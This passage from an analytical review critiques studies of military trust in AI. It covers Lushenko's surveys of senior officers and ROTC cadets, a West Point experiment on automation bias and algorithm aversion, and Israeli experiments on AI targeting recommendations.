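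The first argument shows that the war matters strategically, but not that the AI helps make strategy. The second is plausible for some features, since officers would presumably want any AI to be accurate. But Lushenko cites research showing that servicemembers distinguish between AI on the battlefield and AI in the war room, and in his own four-type experiment officers trusted machine-run strategy least. They could care about the same features at both levels and still weigh them differently. Until someone runs the survey he proposes, it is safer to treat the results as evidence about a technology that soldiers use in a major war.

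### The sample and the scenarios

Lushenko defends the small sample by arguing that senior officers are hard to reach and that nine ratings from each provide enough observations. This works for the large effects. But his averages have margins of error of about .03 or .04, or up to 0.16 of a point on the officers' scale, which are too wide to settle small differences such as the one between US and international regulation. The comparison of other countries is weaker still, because each of the six appeared in only about a sixth of the scenarios.

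Rating nine scenarios with nine features each is also tiring. Lushenko replies that this is within the limit earlier research found tolerable. He included an attention check and showed officers one scenario twice, before and after the nine, and their answers matched 87 percent of the time. His minimum time for completing the survey was less demanding, at one minute, which would leave under seven seconds per scenario. He reports that the results hold when he controls for attentiveness.

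Random assignment also produced some strange combinations, such as a communication relay that causes civilian casualties. Lushenko concedes this but argues that such combinations resemble the uncertainty of military planning, particularly with AI whose workings nobody can see. Even under that uncertainty, planners would want to know how a relay would kill 200 people. Officers who found a scenario absurd may have ignored the odd detail or rated the whole system lower. Lushenko also estimated trust in five hypothetical systems with specified combinations of features, and says these simulations reinforce his results.

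In 2026, Lushenko claimed that the sample represents senior officers at the two colleges. This is consistent with his earlier statement that it does not represent the military, because those officers are a much smaller population. But the claim gives little support to the article's conclusions about "servicemembers," a word that also covers privates and sergeants. Lushenko says he is cautious not to over-generalize, and he calls for studies of other ranks and countries. He also acknowledges that he surveyed officers at only one point in time and that a questionnaire does not reproduce the anxiety and lack of sleep of a real crisis.

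### Advice on doctrine and international law

In the commentary, Lushenko asks military leaders to clarify the warfighting concepts behind AI-enabled technologies and the policies that govern their use. He also wants doctrine to specify where the technologies belong, including their domain, echelon and purpose. He warns that leaders should lower their expectations and prepare for AI to disappoint them.

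The experiment offers some support for the advice on doctrine. Officers trusted shared control more than full autonomy, so doctrine on when a person must share control would address a feature that affected their ratings. Lushenko did not test whether clearer doctrine would raise trust.

Lushenko also wants policymakers to explain where US policy on autonomous weapons agrees with international law and where it departs from it. He welcomes the declaration on responsible military use of AI that the Biden administration announced in February 2023, which reinforces the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons and encourages other countries to adopt common norms. However, officers in the experiment compared regulated systems with unregulated ones and read no explanation of policy. Telling them where the United States departs from international law might even reduce their trust. Since US regulation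 earned nearly as much trust as international regulation, the results support clear domestic rules about as strongly as international ones, and the United States can write domestic rules without waiting for other countries to agree.

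## Cadets' answers, and how soldiers act on AI advice

Most of the people who work with military AI will be younger than the officers at the war colleges. In November 2023, a month after the war college surveys, Lushenko gave the nine-feature survey to cadets in the Reserve Officers' Training Corps, which prepares university students to become officers. Nearly five hundred cadets completed it, about five times the number in the officer sample, and they gave over four thousand ratings.

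### The gap between cadets and senior officers

In his Modern War Institute commentary, Lushenko reports that the cadets trusted AI more than the senior officers did. They were also more willing to work with less precise systems, which misidentify more targets, particularly when those systems contributed most to the mission. He gives no average ratings for the cadets, so the commentary doesn't show how large the gap was.

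Lushenko denies that misplaced optimism explains the cadets' greater trust. The cadets do seem to accept more errors deliberately in return for more success. But a cadet who has never dealt with the aftermath of a mistaken strike may underestimate the harm errors cause, which would also be a kind of optimism. Accepting this trade-off may also reflect the cadets' support for such systems more than their trust in them.

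The officers and cadets differ in much more than age, so the gap that Lushenko calls generational may have other causes. The officers had served for many years, and their rank made them responsible for what their units did. Many lieutenants leave the military or never reach a war college, and those who do reach one may always have been more cautious than their peers. If age does explain the gap, there are still two possible reasons. People who grew up with computers may trust AI for life, or today's cadets may grow warier as they get older, as any generation might.

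Random assignment can't separate these explanations, because it determined which scenarios people read, not whether they were cadets or colonels. Comparing officers of the same age but different rank would show whether rank matters, and comparing civilians in their twenties and forties would show whether the gap exists outside the military. Following the same cadets through their careers would be better, but it would take twenty years. Within the war college sample, Lushenko found that rank made only a limited difference to trust, which he attributes to strong professional enculturation. But those officers were close in rank, so this finding is weak evidence of how cadets and colonels differ.

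In the 2024 podcast by Lushenko and colleagues, Sparrow warns against deferring to the young. He says that people who grow up with a technology may have learned that the old fears about it were silly, or they may have grown so used to the harm it does that they no longer notice it. The cadets' higher ratings are consistent with either explanation.

Lushenko cites a 2025 study by Miron and colleagues of British officers at the Joint Services Command and Staff College. By his account, these officers also judged AI by a defined set of considerations, largely the same as those in his own research, whether the decision was tactical, operational or strategic. They are much closer in seniority to his war college sample than the cadets are, so the study supports his view that such considerations matter beyond the United States. His summary gives no effect sizes, so it doesn't show whether British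 officers would also put civilian deaths first or whether they trust AI as much as American officers do.

### Lushenko and Sparrow's article on cadets

Lushenko and Sparrow published *Artificial Intelligence and U.S. Military Cadets' Attitudes About Future War* in the journal *Armed Forces & Society* in October 2024. They question the assumption, common in earlier research, that junior personnel will trust AI in future wars. In the podcast, Lushenko says the article introduces a typology of military AI, and he describes its results in terms of minotaur warfare and AI for strategic decisions. His experiment on four ways of using AI uses the same terms, so the article probably used those four types. Neither the podcast nor the commentary connects the article to the nine-feature survey of cadets, so the two sets of results are best kept separate.

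Lushenko mainly reports that cadets "can be trained to trust and support minotaur warfare" about as much as they already trust AI used for strategic decisions. If so, they trusted strategic AI more than minotaur warfare before the training. Senior officers, by contrast, had the least trust in singleton warfare, in which a machine oversees strategy. The two results conflict only if the cadets were also thinking of machine oversight, and they may instead have pictured software that advises a general.

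The claim about training needs a comparison between cadets who had some training and cadets who had none, and Lushenko describes no such comparison. The finding might instead be that cadets with more education or experience gave higher ratings, which would not show whether education caused the higher ratings. That pattern would also differ from the one among senior officers, where more education went with less trust. Lushenko adds that cadets could be "digital immigrants" as much as digital natives, which fits poorly with a simple generational explanation.

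### West Point cadets and an AI adviser

Ratings of hypothetical systems don't show what people do when a machine's advice conflicts with their own judgment. People may rely on the advice too much, which is called automation bias, or reject it too readily, which is called algorithm aversion. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, give a deadly example of aversion. In 1988 the American warship USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner. By their account, the ship's combat system had correctly identified the plane as civilian, but the crew rejected that identification.

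Their experiment was a game in which respondents identified aircraft as friendly or enemy. Respondents learned three distinguishing features (wing taper, wingtip shape and tail shape) and practiced on five pictures with feedback. They then played ten rounds, each with a time limit of 7 or 10 seconds. The first five rounds were easier, and in some of the last five, one of the features was completely hidden.

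After each answer, respondents usually received advice from an AI algorithm or a human analyst. The adviser had either "undergone extensive testing and training" or was still being tested and trained. The advice was right or wrong at random. Respondents could then keep their answer or change it. In about one round in nine, they received no advice and could not change their answer.

The cadets came from a compulsory international relations course at the US Military Academy at West Point. The course director emailed 529 cadets in May 2025, and 236 completed the survey for a small amount of course credit. The public sample came from a 2022 survey of 9,000 adults in nine countries. To match the cadets, Kahn and colleagues kept only the 702 people who were 25 or younger and had attended university.

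| | Cadets | Public |
|---|---|---|
| Changed their answer, all advice | 6.5% | 11.6% |
| After advice from AI | 6.5% | 12.1% |
| After advice from a human | 6.1% | 11.1% |
| Adviser with extensive testing | 8.5% | 11.7% |
| Adviser still in testing | 4.6% | 11.4% |
| Followed wrong AI advice (automation bias) | 3.9% | 9.0% |
| Did not switch to correct AI advice (algorithm aversion) | 44.4% | 45.1% |

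The paper's summary tables give higher switching rates, 14 percent for cadets and 23 percent for the public. The paper does not explain why the two sets of figures differ. In both sets, cadets changed their answers about 60 percent as often as the public.

The last two rows cover only the easier rounds with AI advice, where respondents could check the answer themselves. Cadets followed wrong advice less than half as often as the public. The rates look low partly because they are shares of all those rounds, including those where the AI was right. Kahn and colleagues estimate that in rounds with wrong advice, 8.3 percent of cadets' answers and 18.2 percent of the public's showed automation bias, after adjusting for differences such as age and practice scores. The cadets' figure is based on only 20 cases, but the difference between the groups is statistically significant.

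The rates of algorithm aversion are much harder to interpret. Kahn and colleagues write that they selected cases in which the AI contradicted the respondent's first answer, but their totals suggest otherwise. The 236 cadets each had five easier rounds, and 44 percent of rounds included AI advice, so about 520 easier rounds should have included it. The analysis covers 516, so it seems to include nearly all of them, even those in which the AI and the cadet agreed. If so, a cadet who answered correctly, got the same answer from the AI and kept it would count as averse to algorithms.

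Since the AI was right about half the time, the highest possible rate of rejecting good advice would be around 50 percent, and both groups came close to that. Cadets who already agreed with the AI could account for most of their group's 44 percent. They identified 77 percent of aircraft correctly in practice rounds, and at that accuracy about 38 of the 44 points would be rounds in which they had no reason to switch. The public got only 52 percent right in practice rounds, so agreement would explain less of its figure. Kahn and colleagues conclude that cadets reject good advice as often as the public does, and that both groups reject good advice more often than they accept bad advice. Neither conclusion is reliable without a recount of the cases in which the AI and the respondent disagreed. Kahn and colleagues concede that people may keep an answer because they are confident in themselves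 rather than because they distrust the AI.

Kahn and colleagues think that West Point's training, which includes AI, probably made cadets less prone to automation bias, though they say they cannot prove it. As in Lushenko's comparison of cadets and senior officers, the groups also differ in other ways. West Point selects its students, and the public sample came from nine countries and answered three years earlier, before most people had used a chatbot. Knowledge of and experience with AI did not predict who followed wrong advice, which counts against an explanation based on AI training. Practice at making decisions under pressure might still matter. The headline of Defense One's *West Pointers can be trained to better evaluate, appreciate AI, study finds* (2026) goes further than the evidence. In the article, Horowitz says the cadets' training is "probably not representative of the average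 military right now."

The effect of testing is the result that best supports Lushenko. The officers he surveyed put more trust in more precise systems, and the West Point cadets changed their answers nearly twice as often when the adviser was well tested. The public barely distinguished between the two advisers. But cadets responded about equally to human and AI advisers, so their concern with an adviser's record may have little to do with AI. Favoring the well-tested adviser also didn't get them better advice, because it was wrong as often as the other one.

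The cadets' opinions also resemble the conditional trust that officers reported in Lushenko's surveys. Cadets were more likely than the public both to see benefits in AI and to call it dangerous. Slightly more cadets disagreed than agreed that AI is more accurate than people, while the public clearly leaned toward agreeing. The experiment cannot test Lushenko's finding about autonomy, because respondents always made the final decision. It also did not vary civilian deaths or regulation, or include senior officers.

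### Israeli personnel and a targeting aid

*Black Box Warfare*, published in the *Journal of Conflict Resolution* in July 2026, put respondents closer to a decision to kill than a game about identifying aircraft, in which a mistake kills nobody even in the story. Yahli Shereshevsky, Ryan Shandler and Michael Gross built a detailed replica of a real AI system that recommends targets, and ran two experiments with a total of 2,015 Israeli military personnel. According to the University of Haifa's *The Use of Military AI Tools vs. “Traditional” Decision-Making in Targeting Processes*, which describes the project, soldiers might defer to AI because it seems objective, or prefer human analysts because they worry about the AI's limits and about who would answer for its mistakes.

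Both experiments compared recommendations from AI with those from human analysts. Shereshevsky (2026) writes in *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields* that participants were more willing to approve a strike when the information came from human intelligence officers. The preference was strongest when the strike would cause a lot of collateral damage, meaning harm to civilians and their property. He and his colleagues found no evidence of automation bias.

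The second experiment added explanations. A reader commenting on Schneier's *AI for Military Support* (2026), which reproduces the paper's abstract, describes them as three pieces of source data shown with each strike scenario. Shereshevsky writes that the more detailed information eliminated the gap between AI and human analysts. The abstract makes the weaker claim that explanations reduced aversion and led to more thoughtful evaluations.

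The Israeli participants became especially reluctant to rely on AI when civilians were at risk, which is the strongest outside support for Lushenko's finding on civilian deaths. It also suggests that the reaction is specific to AI, which his survey could not show. His officers rated AI much lower when it killed many civilians, but they might have marked down a human crew just as much. However, Lushenko's scenarios stated how many people had died, while participants deciding on a strike had only an estimate of the harm to come.

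The effect of explanations complicates his account. His nine features did not include an explanation of why a system had reached its conclusion, so an officer who rated an imprecise system poorly might have felt differently after seeing its evidence. The earlier study of the American public found no role for transparency, but it measured people's beliefs, while the Israeli team supplied information.

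Increasing trust by explaining a recommendation is an improvement only if the recommendation deserves that trust. Kahn and colleagues cite research showing that explanations that are too simple or too demanding can increase misplaced trust, especially among people who know little about AI. Similarly, approval rates can show that soldiers favor human analysts over AI, but not whether they catch the AI's errors. Soldiers who approved nearly everything from both sources would still be rubber-stamping, even though they deferred no more to machines than to humans. The West Point design is better suited to finding automation bias because each picture has a right answer.

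The Israeli experiments compared sources of advice for a human decision-maker, so they cannot show what soldiers think of full autonomy. Based on Shereshevsky's summary and the abstract, they also did not compare trust with support, so they did not test the trust paradox.

### From a rating to a decision

None of these studies asked the same people to rate a particular system and then act on its advice. The nearest evidence comes from West Point, where Kahn and colleagues also measured general attitudes to AI with seven statements. They call this measure trust in AI, although it covers matters such as whether AI is exciting or sinister. Cadets had slightly more favorable attitudes than the public, averaging .61 against .59 on a scale from 0 to 1, but followed wrong advice less than half as often as the public. Individuals' attitude scores also did not detectably predict whether they followed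 wrong advice.

This is a reason not to read the trust ratings in Lushenko's surveys as forecasts of behavior. A cadet who gives a system 4 out of 5 may still check its work carefully, and a colonel who gives it 2 may approve its recommendations when there is no time to do anything else. A rating of one described system might predict behavior better than a general attitude toward AI does, because it concerns that specific system.

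Soldiers also act under orders. Kahn and colleagues note that if standard procedures tell personnel to rely on an AI more than its accuracy warrants, the resulting mistakes come from the organization, not from anyone's bias. Lavender, an Israeli system that helps identify suspected combatants in Gaza, is a disputed example. Early reports said operators approved its suggestions in as little as 20 seconds, which seems to be the opposite of what the Israeli experiments found. Kahn and colleagues think those reports were probably wrong and that the system's use reflected the level of confidence commanders had decided to accept. If they are right, an individual operator's trust may have mattered less than the threshold commanders set.

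Reluctance to follow AI does not necessarily mean fewer strikes. In Shereshevsky's hypothetical example, a human-led process finds 100 lawful targets a year and an AI system finds 50 a day. Soldiers who rejected nine out of ten of the AI's targets would still approve more than 1,800 a year.
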